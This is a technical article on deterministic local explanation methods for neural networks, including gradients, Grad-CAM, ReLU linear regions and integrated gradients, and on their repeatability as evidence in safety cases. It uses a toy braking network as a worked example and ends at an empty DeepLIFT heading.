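# Deterministic local explanations of neural networks and their use in safety assurance

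## Local explanations, determinism and safety assurance

A local explanation is an account of why a neural network gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why an image classifier labelled a photograph a cat or why a driving system braked at a given moment. An explanation method is deterministic if it returns the same explanation every time it runs on the same network and input with the same settings. Determinism is useful in safety assurance because engineers who want to put neural networks into cars, aircraft or medical devices have to show an outside assessor that the system is safe, and evidence that changes on every run is hard to check.

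A neural network is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers, the input features (pixel brightnesses, sensor readings, entries on a loan application), and returns one or more scores. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of ways to certify networks, describes the computation as a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit a set of examples. After training, the weights no longer change, so the network is one fixed function.

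### A network small enough to work by hand

Two inputs and two ReLU units are enough to show why explaining a network is harder than writing it down. Suppose a toy braking system receives two sensor readings, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 2, and computes

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)

f = 2·h1 + h2

The system brakes when f > 3. At x = (2, 1), the first unit outputs h1 = 2, the second outputs h2 = 1, and f = 5, so the system brakes. Which input caused the braking?

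The three lines above are the whole mechanism, yet the question has no obvious answer. Increasing x1 raises both units, while increasing x2 raises h1 and lowers h2. The answer also depends on whether we compare this input with both sensors reading zero or with both reading slightly less than they do. Explanation methods handle these points differently, and several deterministic methods, each internally consistent, give different answers for this input.

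Local explanations come in two forms. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) write it as a vector r = (r1, …, rd), with one relevance value for each of the d entries of the input. For images, software usually displays these values as a heat map over the image. Many attribution methods start from the gradient, the list of rates at which the output changes when each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

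The other form is a sufficient feature set, a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction however the remaining features vary within a stated range. For the toy system, an example would be "while this reading stays where it is, the system brakes whatever the other reading is", which is either true or false. Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish attribution methods, which estimate their scores heuristically, from methods that search for sufficient sets, which identify features that logically imply the decision and so can provide a guarantee.

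Explanations can also be global or local, and post-hoc or built in. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, while a local one covers a single prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to a finished model. Some models have their explanation built in. In a small decision tree, for example, the path from the root to the answer gives the reasons. The methods discussed here are mostly local and post-hoc, since large networks are too complicated to read directly.

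### Repeatability, reproducibility and agreement

A "deterministic explanation" can mean that the method gives the same result each time it is run, that it gives the same numbers on different hardware and software, or that separately trained networks yield the same explanation. A method can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

Repeatability is the easiest property to test. Warnecke and colleagues ran six explanation methods on four security systems: two detectors of Android malware, one of malicious PDF files, and one of vulnerabilities in source code. They explained the same sample several times, listed the k most relevant features from each run, and measured the overlap between two lists Ti and Tj as |Ti ∩ Tj| / k. A method passes if the overlap stays close to 1 for any pair of runs. They call this property stability, but that word more often means how little an explanation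 changes when the input changes slightly, so repeatability is the less ambiguous name.

One of the six methods, LEMNA, makes hundreds of randomly altered copies of the input and fits a mixture of linear models to the network's responses. When Warnecke and colleagues ran it twice on the same PDF file, some of the features with the highest relevance in the first run received very little in the second, and vice versa. An analyst who saw only the first run could not have known this.

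Averaged over three runs, plain gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored 1.000 on all four systems. These three methods perform a fixed sequence of calculations on the network's weights. The other three, LEMNA, LIME and SHAP, rely on random alterations and never reached 0.5. SHAP scored 0.007 on the malware detector that reads raw program code, where inputs have up to half a million features. A limited number of random variations covers very little of an input that size, which helps explain the low score.

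A random method can technically meet the definition of determinism if its seed, the number that starts the random generator, is fixed. LIME with a fixed seed, for example, returns the same explanation every time. But the seed is an arbitrary setting, and a different seed would have produced a different explanation. Settings also affect the explanations of methods that involve no randomness. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods respond to their own parameters, found that the heat maps from one method changed greatly with the radius of the blur it applies to the image and with the number of optimisation steps. A record of an explanation is therefore incomplete without the settings used to produce it.

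Moving to another machine can also change the result. Computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum matters. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (1 + 10¹⁶) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while 1 + (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs) break long sums into pieces and add them in an order that depends on the chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that repeated runs on one device typically match, but that different chip designs need not use the same routine. *Reproducibility* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used software library PyTorch, gives no guarantee of identical results across releases or platforms, or between a GPU and an ordinary processor (CPU), even with identical seeds.

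According to that page, several of PyTorch's fast routines for attention, the core operation of language models, are deterministic when computing predictions (the forward pass) but by default not when computing gradients (the backward pass). A prediction may therefore be identical to the last bit across runs while a gradient-based explanation of it differs. PyTorch has a setting that enforces deterministic routines, but they are often slower.

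Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022), in *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, found that these differences hardly matter in practice for networks that are already trained. Working at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, they ran two well-known image classifiers on several machines and used Grad-CAM, a method that builds a heat map from gradients at a network's last convolutional layer, to explain the results. For a photograph of a spaniel and a cat, one of the classifiers gave "cocker spaniel" a probability of 0.56762594 on a CPU and 0.56761914 on a GPU, and its explanations did not depend on the machine.

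Training was much harder to make repeatable. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich built a small network with 991,041 weights to tell cats from dogs and trained it on 2,000 pictures. They set three environment variables and seeded the random generators of Python and two numerical libraries. They also gave separate seeds to the random flipping, rotating and zooming of the pictures and to the layer that randomly switches units off during training. This made training repeatable on each machine, but not across machines. After 90 passes through the data, the GPU-trained network had an accuracy of 0.849 and the CPU-trained one 0.836, with completely different weights. Given a picture of a Chow Chow, the first classified it correctly as a dog with a score of 88 percent, while the second classified it as a cat with a score of 76 percent. Each network produced the same heat map every time, but the two networks'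 maps differed from each other.

A second, more elaborate network also needed fixed seeds for the starting weights of its convolutional layers, and even then its training was reproducible only on CPUs. Making it reproducible on a GPU required replacing one type of layer and removing the connections that skip over layers, which left a network with little resemblance to the original. Both networks were untuned proofs of concept, so the exact gap between machines means little. But there is good evidence elsewhere that training magnifies tiny differences. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit in the starting weights led to a vastly different final model. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites Pham and colleagues, who found that low-level nondeterminism alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9 percent between identical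 training runs, and accuracy on single classes by up to 52.4 percent.

Two training runs usually produce two different networks, whose explanations may also differ. In *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, Young, Booth and colleagues (2019) tested whether explanations were repeatable on the same network and whether they agreed across networks, using networks that distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. Running Grad-CAM twice on the same network and image gave identical maps, a score of 1 on a standard index of image similarity. Kernel SHAP, which samples at random, averaged 0.92. They then compared maps from three networks with the same measured performance, and similarity varied by 20 percent on average for both methods. In one example, a network correctly identified a melanoma with 0.999 confidence, while another with the same measured performance classified it as a harmless mole with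 0.996 confidence. The maps for the mistaken network highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that such disagreement has practically no limit. Their proof starts with a classifier that chooses between two labels by the sign of a score, and almost any unrelated function (it need only be bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable). Within each region where the classifier gives one label, they shift the unrelated function by a constant until its sign matches that label. The resulting classifier gives exactly the same labels as the original, but outside a thin band along the decision boundary it has the gradients of the unrelated function. Real networks also disagree, though less severely. On a German credit-risk dataset, Black and colleagues found that models of similar accuracy shared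 on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, traced the sources of the disagreement. They trained pools of 100 networks, varied one source of randomness at a time, and compared attributions only between networks that were about equally accurate and predicted the same class. On tabular data, varying the random starting weights generally produced less overlap than shuffling the training data or switching units off at random. On images, the sources differed less. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap is evidence that two networks rely on different features, but does not prove that they work by different mechanisms.

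Differences between the explanations of different networks do not count against an explanation method. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) treats some consistency across networks as desirable but not required. If two networks compute different functions, faithful explanations of them should differ, and in the melanoma example the difference revealed that one network was relying on the wrong thing. For safety work, an explanation is evidence about one particular set of weights, so retraining the network means collecting that evidence again.

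### Why an assessor wants repeatable evidence

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Verification checks the system against its written specification. For a neural network, it can produce a mathematical proof that no input within a stated range changes the decision, or a counterexample. Validation checks whether the specification was right for the setting where the system will work, such as a road or hospital ward. A safety case combines the results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), the practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974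 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, and has since spread to rail, cars, aviation, medicine and defence.

An assessor who did not build a system will want to reproduce the developer's explanations of it, such as a heat map in which a braking network responded to the pedestrian and not to a shadow. If the map comes out different, the assessor cannot tell whether the developer made a mistake, changed the network afterwards, or simply drew another random sample. Nondeterminism also hinders reproducing failures and regression testing (checking that an update has not broken anything), according to *Determinism-Preserving GPU Spatial Sharing with Vitamin-E* (2026). A change in a heat map after a software update is informative only if the map would have stayed the same without the update. The computing society ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* page distinguishes repeatability, where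 researchers can repeat their own result, from reproducibility, where an independent group obtains it with the original materials. An assessor needs reproducibility, which in practice means agreeing beforehand on the software, the hardware and how many decimals have to match.

A repeatable explanation can still be wrong. A method that ignored the network and marked the top left corner of every image would get a perfect score on the repeated-run test. Plain gradients scored 1.000 for repeatability on all four of the security systems that Warnecke and colleagues examined. But on the system that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, deleting the features that gradients ranked highest reduced the network's score far less than deleting the ones LIME picked. LIME had found the features that mattered more on that system, even though its explanations varied between runs.

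The German experiments include a similar case. For the photograph of the spaniel and the cat, one classifier's map for "toy poodle" most strongly highlighted empty space next to the animal, identically on every machine. A map that looks odd to a person fails only on plausibility, since the network might really have used the background. The map for "Persian cat" is more troubling. It highlighted the paws, but when Leventi-Peetz and Östreich cut them out of the picture, "Persian cat" rose from sixteenth place to second. The region that the map marked as the main evidence for the cat seems to have been lowering the cat's score. The case proves little about Grad-CAM in general, because it involves a single photograph and cutting a piece out of a picture creates an unusual picture. Still, the agency later judged in a white paper, BSI (2025), that the problems of post-hoc explanations make their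 secure and reliable use in assessment procedures questionable.

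## Gradients and the linear regions of ReLU networks

The gradient is the easiest local explanation of a neural network to compute, because the software that trains networks already computes gradients. During training, the software differentiates the network's error with respect to its weights in order to adjust them. For an explanation, it keeps the weights fixed and differentiates one output score with respect to each input feature. For the toy braking system at (2, 1), this gives the gradient (3, 1). Lowering x1 by 0.1 lowers f by 0.3, and lowering x2 by 0.1 lowers f by 0.1.

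*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned such gradients into saliency maps, which are heat maps for one image and one class. A colour pixel has three brightness values and therefore three gradients, and the map shows the largest of them in absolute value. Because the map drops the sign, a bright spot can mark a pixel that raises the class score or one that lowers it. The map also measures how sensitive the score is to a pixel, which can differ greatly from how much the pixel contributed to the score.

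The difference is easiest to see when an output has levelled off, or saturated. Suppose the toy system sends f to a brake with a maximum force of 3, so that the braking force is b = f − max(0, f − 3). At (2, 1), f is 5 and b is 3. A small change in either sensor leaves the force at 3, so the gradient of b is (0, 0). With both sensors at zero, the force would be 0, so the readings account for all of the braking force even though the gradient is zero.

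Image classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. The softmax flattens out as a probability approaches 1, so its gradient there is close to zero. Differentiating the score before the softmax avoids this flat region but not those inside the network, where a ReLU unit that is off passes no gradient. Integrated gradients works around this saturation by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input.

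### Grad-CAM

Some refinements of the saliency map barely depend on the class. Guided backpropagation, for example, passes back only positive gradients, and only through units that are on. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) applied it to a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the maps for the two classes looked almost the same. The paper's own method works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern occurs at each position. Feature maps late in the network respond to things like object parts and still record roughly where they are.

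For a class with score y, the software computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map Ak. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each map, which gives one weight per map:

αk = (1/Z) · Σi Σj ∂y/∂Ak(i, j)

The heat map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative cells set to zero:

L = ReLU(Σk αk · Ak)

Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU to keep only the evidence for the class, and because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the image. Finally, bilinear interpolation, which fills in values smoothly between neighbouring cells, enlarges L to the size of the image.

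For VGG, a widely used image classifier, the grid has 14 × 14 cells. The input is 224 × 224 pixels, so each cell covers a block of 16 × 16 pixels, which could contain an entire distant pedestrian. Stretching the grid smooths the map without adding detail. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that their map locates the cat but does not show why the network called it a tiger cat. They multiply the map by the one from guided backpropagation to recover the stripes and pointed ears.

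Averaging the gradients can distort a Grad-CAM map more than the coarse grid does. Suppose a single feature map has two cells with values 1 and 2, and the score is y = 3·A(1) − A(2). The first cell adds 3 to the score and the second subtracts 2. The gradients, 3 and −1, average to 1, so the Grad-CAM map is (1, 2), and its brightest cell is the one that lowers the score. This kind of error is one possible explanation for the "Persian cat" map in the German experiments, which highlighted paws even though removing them raised the cat's score.

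A variant called HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives (3, −2) in this example. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proves that HiResCAM maps reflect the locations the network used, for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer. Grad-CAM has no such guarantee, and its maps were often bigger and rounder than HiResCAM's. The two methods agree when the network averages each feature map before a final linear layer, because every cell of a map then has the same gradient.

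The evidence for Grad-CAM includes a localisation test, in which Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the brightest part of each map and compared it with the object's true position. Grad-CAM's boxes were wrong for 56.5 percent of images, compared with 61.1 percent for plain gradients. But this measures something closer to plausibility than faithfulness, because a network may recognise a boat by the water around it, and a faithful map would then highlight the water and fail the test.

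### Exact answers inside a linear region

In most functions, a gradient is only an approximation that gets worse with distance. In a ReLU network it is exact over a whole area. The ReLUs are its only nonlinear step, so once we know which units are on (have a positive output), the rest of the calculation is linear. For a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = v·ReLU(Wx + b) + c, the ReLU acts like a diagonal matrix D with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off:

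f(x) = vDW·x + vD·b + c

The gradient is vDW. In the toy system, W has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), b is (−1, 0), v is (2, 1) and c is 0. At the input x = (2, 1) both units are on, so D is the identity matrix and f = 3·x1 + x2 − 2.

This formula holds wherever both units stay on, which means wherever x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2. That area is a linear region. The toy system has four of them, one for each on/off pattern:

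| h1 | h2 | Region | f | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 > x2 | 3·x1 + x2 − 2 | (3, 1) |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 − 2 | (2, 2) |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 > x2 | x1 − x2 | (1, −1) |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1, x1 ≤ x2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Moving from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1) stays inside the first region, and the gradient correctly predicts that f falls by 1.5, to 3.5. Moving to (1, 2) instead crosses the border x1 = x2. The first region's formula gives 3 there, a value at which the system would not brake, but the true value is 4. The gradient changes abruptly at the border, so two nearly identical inputs on opposite sides of it get different explanations.

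Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proved that the same holds for networks of any depth. Each unit in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs, so it is on when a linear inequality holds. Once the first layer's pattern is fixed, its outputs are linear in the inputs, so the second layer's conditions are linear too, and so on through the network. Every pattern that occurs therefore corresponds to a polytope, a convex shape with flat sides, defined by one inequality for each ReLU unit.

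Chu and colleagues used this result to build an explanation method, OpenBox. For a given input, it returns the coefficients of the local linear formula and the non-redundant inequalities that bound the region. They compared it with LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered inputs, using small greyscale pictures of clothing. OpenBox's formulas reproduced the network's predictions exactly, which the method guarantees, while LIME's fitted models did not and gave some "probabilities" outside the range from 0 to 1. Setting the pixels with the largest OpenBox weights to zero also changed the predictions more than doing the same with LIME's.

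OpenBox gave about half of the pictures and their nearest neighbours identical explanations, because every input in a region has the same coefficients. This makes the explanations more consistent, but it also means the coefficients describe the region rather than the individual picture.

### Why the policy chose this action

Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2025), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, applied these regions to control policies, networks that choose an action for an autonomous system. Earlier work had mostly explained a simplified copy of the policy. Woods and colleagues, who work at the University of York, object that such a copy performs worse than the original and may not behave like it, so an explanation of the copy cannot support a claim that the original is safe. Their algorithm explains an action in four steps:

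1. Run the policy on the input and record which units are on.
2. Write an inequality for each unit. Its weighted sum is positive if the unit is on, and zero or negative if it is off.
3. Add inequalities which require the chosen action's score to be higher than the score of every other action.
4. Remove every inequality that the others already imply.

If the policy ends in a softmax, the third step can still use the raw scores, because a softmax does not change their order. The fourth step uses linear programming, a standard technique for maximising a linear expression under linear constraints. To test an inequality a·x ≤ c, the algorithm maximises a·x subject to all the other inequalities. If the maximum is at most c, the inequality is redundant and the algorithm deletes it.

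We can apply this to the toy system by treating "do not brake" as an action with a constant score of 3. At (2, 1), the first two steps give x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2. The system brakes when the braking score, 3·x1 + x2 − 2, exceeds 3, so the third step adds 3·x1 + x2 > 5. This makes the first inequality redundant because x1 is at most 2, so x1 + x2 = (3·x1 + x2) − 2·x1 > 5 − 4 = 1. The inequality x1 > x2 is still needed, since (1.1, 1.9) satisfies the others but violates it. The explanation is that the system brakes because 3·x1 + x2 > 5 and x1 > x2.

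Woods and colleagues call such a list minimally complete, but it is minimal only as a description of the region. The toy system can brake without x1 > x2. Where x1 ≤ x2 and h1 is on, f equals 3·x1 + x2 − 2 plus (x2 − x1). The added term is never negative, so 3·x1 + x2 > 5 guarantees braking on both sides of the border. The condition x1 > x2 marks where the formula for f changes, and a reader could easily mistake it for a reason to brake.

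Woods and colleagues propose listing the region's corners instead, because they show the lowest and highest value of each input. Here the corners are (5/3, 0), (2, 0), (2, 2) and (1.25, 1.25), so x1 runs from 1.25 to 2 and x2 from 0 to 2. These ranges are easier to read than the inequalities, but they are not equivalent to them. For example, the point (1.3, 0.1) lies within both ranges, but f is only 2 there and the system does not brake. Finding the corners also becomes impractical as inputs are added, since even a box in D dimensions has 2^D corners.

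### Why it did not choose another

An operator may also want to know why the policy did not choose another action. The York algorithm first checks, again by linear programming, whether the policy would choose that action anywhere in the current region. If it would, the answer is the inequality that separates the two actions. The toy system brakes at (2, 1) but would refrain at (1, 0.5), which is in the same region, so the answer to "why not refrain?" is 3·x1 + x2 > 5.

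If the other action never wins in the current region, the algorithm flips units in the on/off pattern, first one at a time, then two at a time, and so on. It stops at the first pattern that has a region where the other action wins, and returns the inequalities on which the two patterns differ. At (0.2, 0.5), both toy units are off, f is 0, and the system does not brake. In the region where only h2 is on, f never exceeds 1, but braking is possible in the region where only h1 is on, so the answer to "why not brake?" is that x1 + x2 is not above 1.

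This answer is true but incomplete. At (0.5, 0.6) the sum is 1.1, and f is only 0.2. The sum has to exceed 2.5 to make the system brake without turning on h2, so an operator who took the inequality as advice on how to trigger the brake would be wrong. The number of flipped units is also a poor measure of distance, because reaching a region one flip away can require a large change in the inputs. If several patterns at the same distance qualify, the algorithm returns whichever it tests first. The result is repeatable, but it depends on how the units are numbered, which has no effect on what the network does.

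The search can be long. A policy with 100 units has 100 patterns at one flip, 4,950 at two and 161,700 at three, and many of these patterns correspond to no region. Woods and colleagues expect the search to end quickly in practice, but their paper reports no experiments, so it gives no running times, network sizes or evidence on whether operators understand the answers. They acknowledge that their argument is purely theoretical and that they need feedback from users and regulators, for example in shipping.

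Villani, Albini and colleagues (2024), in *PICE*, answer a similar question by measuring distance in the input space. Their method finds the closest counterfactual, meaning an input that gets a different decision. It maps every region of the network, cuts the regions along the decision boundary, and finds the nearest point on the other side. They proved that no counterfactual is closer. For the toy system at (2, 1), the nearest input without braking is (1.4, 0.8), where f is exactly 3. An operator can conclude directly that the system would not have braked if the readings had been 1.4 and 0.8.

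The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Villani and colleagues tested PICE on networks with three hidden layers of seven units, and each counterfactual on census data took about 64 seconds. A faster variant searches only regions found by random sampling around the input. It took 0.7 seconds, but its counterfactuals were on average about eight times as far from the input, and it is deterministic only if the user fixes the seed. Another variant searches only regions that contain data points. It took 0.5 seconds and matched the full method's average distance without random sampling. This variant looks like the better compromise for a safety case, although the proof of minimality no longer covers it.

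### How many regions there are

A network with n ReLU units has 2^n possible on/off patterns. This is an upper limit on the number of regions, and most networks have far fewer because many patterns cannot occur for any input. Three lines, for instance, divide a plane into at most seven regions, one fewer than the eight patterns of three units. In deeper layers the borders are no longer straight. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, show a network with three units in its first layer and one in its second. The second-layer border bends wherever it crosses one of the three first-layer lines, and it cuts six of the seven regions in two, giving 13 regions out of 16 possible patterns.

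The number of regions can still become very large. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) restates a result by Montúfar and colleagues that this number can grow exponentially with a network's depth, but only polynomially with its width. More inputs also allow more regions. A single layer of 100 units creates at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but with 100 or more inputs it can create 2^100 (about 10^30), one for each activation pattern. This favours control policies, which often have few inputs, over image classifiers.

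Most published explanation experiments used very small networks. Chu and colleagues used networks with 10 and 22 hidden units, and PICE's test networks had 21 units. The 22-unit network could in principle have about 4.2 million activation patterns, but its 20,000 training points used 266. OpenBox records only the patterns that data points use, so the count of 266 gives little information about how many regions exist.

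Woods and colleagues cite a parallel algorithm from verification research that can find all the regions of networks with thousands of units, but they consider a full decomposition generally infeasible even for small networks. Both can be true because the number of regions does not depend on the number of units alone. *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2025) moves from each region to its neighbours, and the York search builds on this work. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) processes separate groups of regions in parallel, which made it more than 150 times faster than its competitors. It uses the regions to prove that a controlled system always settles at its resting point. In the paper's introductory example, a network with eight units and two inputs has 16 regions, out of 256 possible activation patterns.

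Other researchers store all the regions in a decision tree. For the toy system, the tree would test whether x1 + x2 > 1, then whether x1 > x2, and would end in one of the four formulas in the table. In *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Logemann and Veith use such trees to study agents trained to disrupt the voltage in a power grid. In *Towards Formal Explainability*, Schlüter (2025) extends the idea to convolutional networks and prunes the branches that no input can reach. These trees behave exactly like the network, so they avoid York's objection to simplified copies, but they can have as many leaves as there are regions.

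Explaining a single prediction with the York algorithm avoids most of this computation. The algorithm runs the network once and solves one linear program per inequality, however many other regions there are.

### Inequalities over pixels

A person can read the inequalities that define a linear region when there are only a few, about inputs such as speed and heading, but the list quickly becomes too long to read when the inputs are pixels. Woods and colleagues expected its length to grow in proportion to the number of units, but Gaines and Bi proved that, for almost all fully connected ReLU networks, a region has on average at most 2d borders, where d is the number of inputs. Once redundant inequalities are removed, the average length of the list therefore stays within this limit, however large the network is.

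The limit is still high for images. A greyscale picture of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the average can be as high as 1,568 inequalities per region. Gaines and Bi also proved that if the first layer has at least 784 units, every region has at least 784 borders. Each inequality can involve all 784 pixels, so explaining a picture of 784 numbers can take more than 600,000 coefficients. In their experiments, regions that contained data points tended to have more borders than the rest.

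A computer can still use such a list, for example to check whether another picture falls in the same region. A person would need to see the coefficients as an image, which is again a gradient heat map. Chu and colleagues did this for a network that distinguished coats from pullovers. The result was exact, but they found it cluttered and hard to understand.

Chu and colleagues got clearer pictures by training another network whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. Its coefficients highlighted the collar and breast of the coats and the shoulders of the pullovers. Its test accuracy was 86.7 percent, against 86.8 percent without the constraint. Woods and colleagues also recommend sparser weights. But Chu and colleagues' network had only ten hidden units, and a single region, bounded by four inequalities, contained 7,874 of the 8,000 training pictures. Gaines and Bi's minimum does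 not apply here, because it assumes unrestricted inputs and weights with no special structure. The explanation was readable largely because the constrained network was close to a single linear classifier, whose weights could be displayed without working out the network's regions.

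## Methods that divide the output among the inputs

Several deterministic methods divide a network's output among its inputs, which the gradient does not do. In the toy braking system, for example, the gradient at (2, 1) is (3, 1), which does not show how much of the score of 5 comes from each sensor. Most of these methods aim for completeness, which means that the contributions add up to the output for the given input minus the output for a baseline, a reference input such as a black image or all zeros.

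The simplest method multiplies each gradient by the value of its input. In a linear model, the product of a coefficient and its input is that input's contribution to the prediction (Koenen and Wright, 2023, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*). For the toy system, gradient times input gives 3 × 2 = 6 for x1 and 1 × 1 = 1 for x2. The total is 7, which is 2 more than the score. In this linear region f equals 3·x1 + x2 − 2, and the products leave out the −2. This −2 comes from the first unit's bias, the constant −1 that the unit adds to its weighted sum and that the output layer then doubles.

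Biases can also make gradient times input jump. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a ReLU unit with a bias of −10. Gradient times input is 0 while the unit's input is below 10. When the input rises just above 10, gradient times input jumps to slightly more than 10, although the unit's output is barely above zero.

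### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved both problems by using the gradient at many points instead of one. Their method, integrated gradients, follows a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. It averages the gradient of each feature along the line and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

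For the toy system with baseline (0, 0), the line consists of the points (2α, α), with α running from 0 to 1.

1. The weighted sum of the first unit is 3α − 1, so the unit turns on at α = 1/3. The sum of the second unit is α, so that unit is on along the whole line.
2. The gradient is therefore (1, −1) on the first third of the line and (3, 1) on the rest.
3. The average gradient is 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · 3 = 7/3 for x1, and 1/3 · (−1) + 2/3 · 1 = 1/3 for x2.
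4. x1 has moved by 2 and x2 by 1, so their contributions are 14/3 and 1/3.

These add up to 5, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. The total always equals this difference, because the changes in the output along a path from the baseline to the input must add up to it.

Integrated gradients also works when the output saturates. For the braking force b, which is f capped at 3, gradient times input gives both inputs a contribution of 0 at (2, 1). On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), f reaches 3 at α = 5/7. Integrating the gradients up to that point gives contributions of about 2.95 and 0.05, which add up to the force of 3.

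Sundararajan and colleagues supported their method with axioms, because they found no experiment that could separate a fault in the attribution method from a fault in the network or an artefact of altering the data. Besides completeness, they asked for two main properties:

- Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero contribution. Plain gradients fail this. Going from (0, 1) to (2, 1) changes only x1 and raises the braking force from 0 to 3, but the gradient at (2, 1) is zero.
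- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their layers are arranged. Without this property, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, an attribution may carry information about the architecture.

Many other paths between the baseline and the input also satisfy these axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal credit to two features with interchangeable roles and equal values.

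Software replaces the integral with an average over m points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5 percent of the correct value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the total with the difference in outputs and adding points if they do not match. With a zero baseline and a single point placed at the input, the method reduces to gradient times input.

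The total can be nearly right while a single contribution is far off. With ten evenly spaced points, the last one at the input, the contributions in the toy system are (4.8, 0.4). Their total of 5.2 is 4 percent too high, which passes a 5 percent check, but the contribution of x2 is 20 percent too high. The contributions also depend on where the points are placed. Five points at the ends of equal intervals give (5.2, 0.6), while five at the midpoints give (4.4, 0.2). Both calculations are deterministic, but the first gives x2 three times as much credit as the second.

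### The choice of baseline

A contribution is always relative to a baseline, and different baselines can give very different contributions. For the toy system at (2, 1), integrated gradients gives:

| Baseline | f at the baseline | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 14/3 | 1/3 | 5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| (2, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 6 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

All four rows are correct. Only the first reading differs from the baseline (1, 1), so x1 gets all the credit. Only the second reading differs from the baseline (2, 2), and its lower value reduces the score by 1. A developer who wanted to show that the system relied on a particular sensor could find a baseline that supported the claim.

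Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and gives a network output close to zero, and they use a black image for image classifiers. In their survey of such methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. One reason is that the formula multiplies by xi − x′i, so with a black baseline every completely black pixel gets a contribution of zero. The heat map would then show no contribution from a pedestrian's black clothing, even if the network relied on it. Sarpong and Commey also cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which a zero baseline and an average baseline gave most features of the same input contributions of opposite sign.

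Zero can also be an unusual value. If the toy sensors measured distance, two zeros would mean an obstacle was touching the car, which is not a neutral input. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" For handwritten digits they used an all-zero image, because the background of the pictures is zero. For DNA they used the typical frequencies of the four letters, or averaged the results over shuffled copies of the sequence. Shuffling is random, so making the explanation repeatable requires recording the shuffled copies or the seed.

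An engineer can also choose the baseline to suit a particular question. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) suggests a reference image with a specific property. For a braking system, this could be the same street scene without the pedestrian. The contributions would then add up to the difference the pedestrian made to the output.

### DeepLIFT

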